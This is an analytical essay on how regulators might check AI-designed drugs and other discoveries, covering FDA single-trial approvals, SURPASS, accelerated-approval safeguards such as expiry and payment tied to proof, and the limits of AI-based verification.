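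The broadest evidence comes from American states, which began passing laws in 1976 that would close government agencies unless legislators renewed them after a review. *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (Kearney, 1990) found that 36 states had adopted such laws and about a third of those had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a great deal of time and money, and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent professional staff. It has abolished around 40 agencies outright since 1977 and changed many others, so reviews can matter when permanent staff carry them out.

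Even there, a deadline can pass without a real decision. In 2019 Texas legislators failed to agree on a bill about the board that licenses plumbers. That failure would have closed the board by accident, but the governor kept it open with emergency powers still in effect from a hurricane two years earlier.

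## Proposals to ease checks on AI discoveries, and safeguards from the drug record

American health officials announced several changes to drug testing in 2026. They said they were mainly worried that companies are moving early research to China, where trials are faster, but the changes will also affect AI-designed drugs. Some changes only help testing start sooner, while others reduce the evidence regulators see before a drug goes on sale, which makes it more important to require that someone confirm the benefit afterwards.

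| Change | What becomes easier | Must anyone confirm the benefit later? |
|---|---|---|
| One-trial default | Getting regular approval, with one main trial instead of two | Not as a rule |
| Plausible mechanism route | Getting custom-made therapies approved after treating a few patients | Companies keep collecting data, usually without a comparison group |
| Operation TrialBlazer pilot | Preparing for a drug's first trial in people | Yes, in the usual later trials |
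| Notification (a proposal) | Starting early trials without the FDA's permission | Yes, in the usual later trials |
| SURPASS | Running one continuous trial, partly with simulated data | Not yet clear |

### One main trial instead of two

For decades the FDA normally expected two main trials before giving a drug regular approval, though it often made exceptions. On 18 February 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the default would be one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". They argued that a second trial is no protection if both have a poor comparison group or a dubious endpoint (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The FDA may still ask for more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or the outcome is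 a surrogate.

They are right that repeating a badly designed trial doesn't fix it, but a second trial does protect against luck. Suppose a trial passes 80 percent of drugs that work and 2.5 percent of those that don't. The share of approved drugs that work then depends on what companies submit:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Approved drugs that work, one trial | Approved drugs that work, two trials |
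|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 78% | 99% |
| 2% | 40% | 95% |

More than half of drugs entering phase 3 have historically succeeded, so today's drugs are closest to the first row. In that row, a second trial catches few useless drugs and rejects 16 of every 100 that work. If AI filled late-stage trials with weaker candidates, relying on one trial would work much worse. The additional evidence the FDA wants would help, but how much depends on what the agency accepts.

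Several former officials objected mainly to how the FDA made the change. Richard Pazdur, who had run its cancer centre, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and why a two-page article had appeared without draft guidance. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was milder, telling Al-Faruque that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence. But he wanted more detail, including how the agency would monitor drugs after approval.

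### Therapies made for one patient

In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ for a rare inherited disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. They used a gene-editing therapy they had designed for his mutation in about six months. The therapy could not be tested in a randomised trial because he was the only possible patient.

That November, Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for such therapies. A company would identify the biological fault, show that the therapy had corrected it, and compare the patient's progress with the known course of the disease. After success in several consecutive patients, each perhaps given a slightly different version of the therapy, the FDA could approve the approach. The company would then have to keep tracking whether the benefit lasted and whether the therapy caused unexpected harm.

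This is reasonable where untreated patients decline predictably, as with the brain disease that cerliponase alfa treats, but riskier where they don't. Sarepta's Duchenne drugs also had a plausible mechanism and raised dystrophin, but a confirmatory trial did not clearly show that they helped boys. Tracking more treated patients would reveal some harms, but without untreated patients for comparison, it might never show whether a modest benefit was real.

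### Starting trials sooner

Before a company can test a new drug in people, it must send the FDA an application describing the drug's chemistry, animal tests and planned trial. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States but take nine months in China. It says unclear requirements are among the reasons companies submit more data than the agency needs.

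The health department has responded with Operation TrialBlazer. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only the manufacturing data that a first trial needs. In a pilot that the FDA opened in September, research institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the agency reviews each part as it arrives (FDA, 2026). These institutions could include university hospitals and contract research firms (FDA, 2026). The FDA keeps its 30-day review and can still stop a trial.

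Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, would go further. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* uses Australia as its model. An ethics committee there reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. Teslo reports that Australian trials start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, based on informal interviews with industry leaders. For the United States, Teslo suggests notification for most ordinary small-molecule drugs and closer federal control of riskier treatments, such as new gene therapies.

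Both ideas speed up testing without letting a company sell an untested drug. The danger is to the volunteers, because a committee without enough toxicology expertise could miss a warning in the animal data. That danger is serious, but it affects dozens of people who are closely observed and have agreed to take part in an experiment.

### SURPASS

On 30 September, the US health department (HHS) launched a more ambitious programme called SURPASS (HHS, 2026). Teams that include a drug company will compete for five years of funding to redesign trials. According to Owens (2026), the department wants trials without separate phases, with data analysed as they arrive and routine work automated. Daria Fedyukina, the programme's manager, saw no reason why it couldn't halve timelines or cut the cost of clinical development tenfold, but acknowledged that savings were hard to estimate.

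Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, describes the programs' aim as a "continuous learning system" in place of disconnected trials. Part of this has already worked in RECOVERY, the British trial of COVID-19 treatments. But RECOVERY had a control group of patients randomly assigned to usual care.

SURPASS may also use computer models to predict how patients would do. *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), a statement from the physicians' group Doctors for America, warns that simulated comparison patients and smaller trials could miss rare or delayed harms. The group also objects that the government hasn't said how it will validate the models. The comparison group in lurbinectedin's LAGOON trial outlived past patients, so a simulated group based on those past patients would probably have made the drug look better than it was.

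The FDA helped plan SURPASS, and Owens quotes Fedyukina as promising no surprises for regulators. However, a trial without phases may have no obvious point where early learning ends and confirmation begins. The teams could solve this by setting the final comparison in advance and keeping a randomised group for it.

### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to shorten trials by producing better drugs. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei speculated that trials of better drugs might take about a year.

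Teslo replies that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Hospitals still have to recruit patients, and the disease still progresses at its own pace, however confident the researchers are. Teslo's best example is osteoporosis. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict patients' responses so well that 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fracture trials are so large and slow that many companies won't pay for them.

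Amodei has a point, though, because trials of drugs with much larger effects need fewer patients. In the earlier example, a disease kills half of untreated patients within two years. If hospitals recruit 20 patients a month, a trial of a drug that cuts deaths to 40 percent needs about 770 patients and takes more than five years, including two years of follow-up. If the drug cuts deaths to 10 percent, the trial needs only about 34 patients. Researchers could instead compare deaths after one year, using about 70 patients, and finish in roughly 16 months.

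That is close to Amodei's year, but it requires a deadly disease and an extraordinary drug. It also leaves safety uncertain. If the drug killed one patient in 100, there would be about a 70 percent chance that none of the 35 people taking it in a trial would die from it. Better drugs also have to exist before they can shorten trials, and so far AI-proposed drugs have done no better in phase 2 than comparable drugs.

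Teslo also argues that AI systems need data from people to predict human results well, but they are trained mostly on data from cells and animals. Quicker early trials would supply the human data. Large final trials instead test whether a drug works, and Teslo would shorten them by using better surrogates.

Better surrogates are arriving slowly. One candidate is circulating tumour DNA, which is cancer DNA found in fragments in the blood. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing Oncology Endpoints*, a report of a February 2026 meeting, describes a project that pooled more than 20 trials. Patients whose levels fell lived longer, but across trials the DNA results were initially only weakly related to overall survival, perhaps because patients switched treatments. Clearing the DNA was strongly related to progression-free survival (R² of about 0.77), which is itself a surrogate.

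AI can help here by measuring whole tumours on scans more consistently, and the FDA has already qualified an AI tool that helps pathologists read liver biopsies. But only about 13 to 16 percent of projects accepted into the agency's biomarker programme have reached qualification. Janet Woodcock, the former FDA official who had approved eteplirsen over her reviewers' objections, told the meeting that producing the evidence is expensive and arduous. SABRE took 12 years to validate bone density even though the trials already existed, and a faster measuring tool doesn't remove the need for such trials.

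### Asking only for evidence that is missing

The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose a middle course between requiring a fixed set of trials and relaxing the requirements generally. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, they argue that regulators should state what uncertainty each requirement resolves. They say regulators should then accept a validated model or a small study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can.

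Their example of a trial that may be unnecessary is one for a biosimilar, a close copy of an existing biological medicine. Laboratories can compare the copy with the original in great detail, and patients have already taken the original for years. The opposite extreme is a new Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people. Confidence in the algorithm that designed the drug is very weak evidence that patients will benefit.

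The principle fits the drug record well. A new osteoporosis drug of a familiar type may need only a bone density trial, while one that changes bone in a new way needs more evidence. An early trial of a PI3K inhibitor could show that tumours shrank, but not whether the side effects killed patients. That required a randomised comparison of deaths.

Someone still has to decide what remains uncertain, and companies will want to keep that list short. Doctors in the 1980s had little doubt that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack helped patients, and CAST proved them wrong. Epstein and Niazi would therefore test models against patients' outcomes instead of against other models, let reviewers see the training data and known failures, and keep monitoring drugs after approval. Their approach relies more on regulators' judgement than a fixed rule does, but Pazdur told the Friends of Cancer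 Research meeting that the FDA has lost experienced staff and much of its protection from political pressure.

### Can AI do the checking?

If AI could check discoveries as fast as it makes them, most of these trade-offs would disappear. AI can sometimes do this in mathematics with the proof checker Lean, but most discoveries have no such checker.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tests the use of AI to check ordinary written solutions in mathematics. One model goes through a solution at several levels of detail and lists possible errors. Another decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to ruin the solution. Splitting the work this way helps because judging a specific objection is easier than finding the flaw in a long argument.

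The amount of work left for experts depends on three numbers. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, R the share of invalid ones the system rejects, and F the share of valid ones it rejects by mistake, then

candidates reviewed per valid one found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F)).

On research-level problems, with F held to 5 percent, R was 35.9 percent when a model simply voted several times on each solution. The two-part method raised it to 58.0 percent, and training the second model raised it to 62.3 percent. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

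| Method | Reviews per valid result, if 1% are valid | If 0.1% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 1,000 |
| Voting | 68 | 675 |
| Two-part method | 45 | 443 |
| With training | 40 | 397 |

The best filter saves experts 60 percent of their work. But if the share of valid candidates falls tenfold, experts do about four times as much work per discovery as they did before the filter existed. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models, so newer ones may do better. Their system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed and helped settle three open conjectures, with proofs that experts then confirmed.

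A careful reader can find an error in a written proof, but a drug's failure may not be evident on paper. No reader of the Concorde trial's protocol could have known that higher CD4 counts would bring so little benefit. The researchers also set their filter's cut-off using problems with known answers, and for a new class of drug, those answers come from finished trials. AI can still check much of the surrounding work, such as whether a powder's X-ray pattern matches a known compound, but it can check only what it receives. ChemoCentryx left the failed first analysis of Tavneos out of its application, so an AI reviewer would have missed it just as the FDA did.

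Judging which research is promising is harder still. In the TASTE study of August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, and testing several models made it more likely that one would reach that score by chance. In a rerun by Sarah Wang in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The study is small, and the human figure means experts often disagree too, but the results don't support letting a model choose which safety proposals to fund.

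### Safeguards for early use

If AI can't do most of the checking, regulators who allow early use need some way to limit the damage from failures. Accelerated approval suggests six safeguards, some of which the FDA has used and some of which it lacked. Each could take a different form outside medicine:

| Safeguard | Treatments | Materials | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming study under way | Most trial patients enrolled before sale | Long-term toxicity tests begun and pollution monitors installed | Comparison group chosen and starting data collected |
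| Automatic expiry | Approval ends on a set date without good results | Permission to manufacture ends | Law lapses unless an evaluation supports it |
| Limited use | Trial hospitals, or patients with no alternative | Small volumes in sealed equipment | A few randomly chosen districts |
| Payment tied to proof | Insurers hold back part of the price | Maker deposits money for a clean-up | Part of a grant depends on publishing results |
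| Cap on unconfirmed approvals | A limit for each company | A limit on long-lasting chemicals awaiting tests | A limit on untested rules at each agency |
| More testing capacity | Permanent trial networks | Shared synthesis and toxicity laboratories | Permanent evaluation teams |

### Starting the study first

Of the safeguards, starting confirmatory testing early has the strongest support in the drug record. Cancer drugs moved from accelerated to regular approval about twice as fast when a confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, although better-organised companies may explain part of the gap. The 2022 reform law lets the FDA require these trials to start early.

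The USC Schaeffer Center's *Enhance the Accelerated Approval Pathway* warns that such a requirement could delay good drugs by moving work from after approval to before it. This risk is real, because trials that started after approval took a median of 18.5 months to begin, and a patient with advanced cancer may not have that long. But companies can avoid much of the delay by planning the confirmatory trial while the early one is still running. A small company may lack the money to do so, and public loans for trials would be better than letting it sell the drug with no trial.

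Makena also showed that starting a trial early doesn't ensure it finishes quickly. Its trial was already enrolling patients when the drug was approved, but took about nine years. The centre suggests adding data from ordinary practice, such as patient registries and medical records, to rely less on recruiting patients. These data can reveal side effects and show how long patients stay on a drug, but they are weaker evidence of benefit than a randomised trial.

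### Letting approvals expire

An accelerated approval stays in force until someone ends it, which is why Makena could remain on sale for four years after a negative trial. The European Union's version, conditional authorisation, must be renewed every year. The EU conditionally authorised ataluren, another Duchenne drug, in 2014, and two later trials missed their main goals. In September 2023 the EU's expert committee recommended against renewal. The company and families objected, the committee re-examined the evidence, and the authorisation ended in March 2025.

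Ataluren stayed approved for more than ten years even though its approval came up for renewal every year, and the last dispute alone took 18 months. Expiry dates helped only once officials were willing to refuse renewal. American laws with expiry dates have had a similar history.

A stricter version would end the approval unless the confirmatory trial succeeded by a fixed date. This would quickly remove drugs that don't work, but also good drugs whose trials were slow for legitimate reasons, such as a slow-growing cancer. The date should therefore depend on how long the outcome takes to appear. For a preschool programme that might be ten years or more, too long for expiry to limit the harm much. For a chemical like GenX, expiry would stop new production but leave the pollution already in the river.

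### Limiting who uses it

Medicare agreed to pay for Aduhelm only in approved trials. Few patients took it, so the drug's failure to win acceptance did much less damage than it might have. But restricting use also holds back treatments that work. If only a tenth of patients can get an effective drug, it does a tenth as much good while the restriction lasts.

Limited use therefore makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when the restriction produces evidence. A trial at 50 hospitals limits use and produces evidence, as did Mexico's introduction of a benefit in randomly chosen villages. Patients who live far from a participating hospital have less access to the treatment. One of the projects announced alongside SURPASS would reduce this problem by preparing hospitals that have never run trials.

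Results from small-scale use can also fail to hold at large scale. Kenya's contract teachers raised test scores when a charity ran the programme but not when the government did. A sealed factory test may similarly be a poor guide to what happens when customers throw a product away.

### Paying less until there is proof

Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an inspector general's estimate that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on accelerated approval drugs whose confirmatory trials had not finished by their planned completion dates. They also report that 17 percent of Medicare cancer patients treated with accelerated approval drugs received one that was later withdrawn.

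Suppose Velorin earns $200 million a year, and insurers withhold half of it until the confirmatory trial succeeds. After three years, $300 million depends on the result, so a company that expects success has good reason to finish the trial quickly. But a company that expects failure still collects $100 million for every year it delays, so withholding payment works much better when the trial also has a deadline.

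Kaltenboeck and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), see other problems with simple discounts. Companies may raise the list price to offset the discount, and a company that ran an honest trial would lose money merely because its drug failed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues would instead base the price on the value of the drug's expected benefit, then adjust it as evidence arrives. For drugs whose benefit is least certain, insurers could pay according to how well patients do.

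For example, the maker of a gene therapy for an inherited blood disorder offered to spread its $2.1 million price over five annual payments. ICER judged the offer good value if the company repaid 80 percent of the price for patients who still needed blood transfusions. Such contracts are hard to run because insurers must follow patients for years, patients change insurers, and a small company may go bankrupt before it repays anything.

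The USC Schaeffer Center argues that lower early payments could discourage companies from using accelerated approval and lead some to seek regular approval instead. Under a 2022 law, price controls can begin nine years after a pill's first approval, even if that approval was accelerated. A pill converted to regular approval after the median 3.2 years would then have less than six years at full price before controls could begin. This is a good reason to return the withheld money after a successful trial, rather than just pay less in the early years.

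### Caps and testing capacity

The FDA has never capped the number of unconfirmed approvals, so there is no direct evidence on how a cap would work. The argument for a cap is that the queue of unconfirmed drugs grows whenever regulators approve drugs faster than hospitals can finish trials.

A single national cap would be dangerous, because three approvals produced 68 percent of the life-years gained in Medicare. A regulator that had reached its cap might have turned one of those drugs away while weaker ones awaited trial results. A limit for each company would avoid most of this risk. Sarepta once had four Duchenne products on accelerated approval, and under a limit of two it would have had to finish a trial or give up a product before adding another. Companies would also have more reason to submit their best candidates first, which should raise the base rate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues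 propose rating companies on whether they finished past trials on time, and a regulator could use such ratings to set the limits.

More testing capacity avoids turning good candidates away, and RECOVERY showed how much a standing network can do, but it is expensive. Makary and Prasad put the price of a main trial at $30 million to $150 million, so 200 trials a year would cost $6 billion to $30 billion. That is less daunting next to current spending, since the $18 billion that Medicare and Medicaid spent on drugs whose trials were late would have paid for 120 to 600 trials, though some of those drugs did help patients.

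More money can't create more patients with a rare disease, however, or make a slow disease progress faster. Materials laboratories can expand more easily, but they also have to wait to learn how a battery or a pollutant behaves after ten years.

### Telling people what is uncertain

Patients often don't know that their drug has only accelerated approval, and some doctors don't either. Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest that doctors ask for informed consent outside trials too, after explaining that the drug may not work and may leave the market. They also want the FDA to rate how uncertain each drug is, separating doubts about the surrogate from doubts about whether the trial will finish. These steps would take doctors' time, and insurers might use a poor rating as an excuse to refuse payment.

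Their most useful idea for AI discoveries may be a public report after each failed confirmatory trial, explaining why the surrogate failed to predict clinical benefit. Anyone who relied on the same surrogate could then reconsider, which would help prevent repeated errors like those described in the NOVA model. The FDA must keep much of the information in drug applications confidential, so Congress would probably have to change the law.

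Public explanations would also help when officials overrule their advisers. The USC Schaeffer Center reports that the FDA follows 97 percent of committee votes for approval but only 67 percent of votes against. The agency can have good reasons to overrule a committee, such as a company fixing a problem the committee found, and the center would require it to publish those reasons.

### Where drugs are a poor guide

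The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals in three decades, few enough for officials to debate each one. GNoME listed 381,000 crystals in one paper. Most of those need no regulator because nobody plans to sell them, so the number that people want to use matters more than the number generated. But if people wanted to use even 1 percent, regulators would have 3,810 to consider, and they would have to set rules for groups of similar candidates instead of judging each one.

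Withdrawal is the main protection in accelerated approval, but it helps people already using a treatment only if they can stop. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that someone who has had gene therapy can't reverse that choice. Nor can a town undo having drunk polluted water, or a child undo a year in a harmful school programme. In these situations, quick withdrawal protects only people who haven't yet been exposed, so the case for testing first is much stronger.

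People with AIDS asked for early access to drugs, knowing they would bear the risk and might benefit. Residents downstream of a chemical factory bear the risk of making a product that benefits customers elsewhere. Having the residents sign consent forms wouldn't change who benefits, so officials have less reason to accept a high failure rate on their behalf.

Accelerated approval also depends on a company that the FDA can question and order to run a trial. Many AI discoveries have nobody in that position. GNoME's developers published their crystal structures for anyone to use, and an agency that drafts a rule with AI has no general duty to find out whether the rule worked. Before allowing early use, a regulator or legislature would have to make someone responsible for running the test, paying for it and stopping use if the result is bad.
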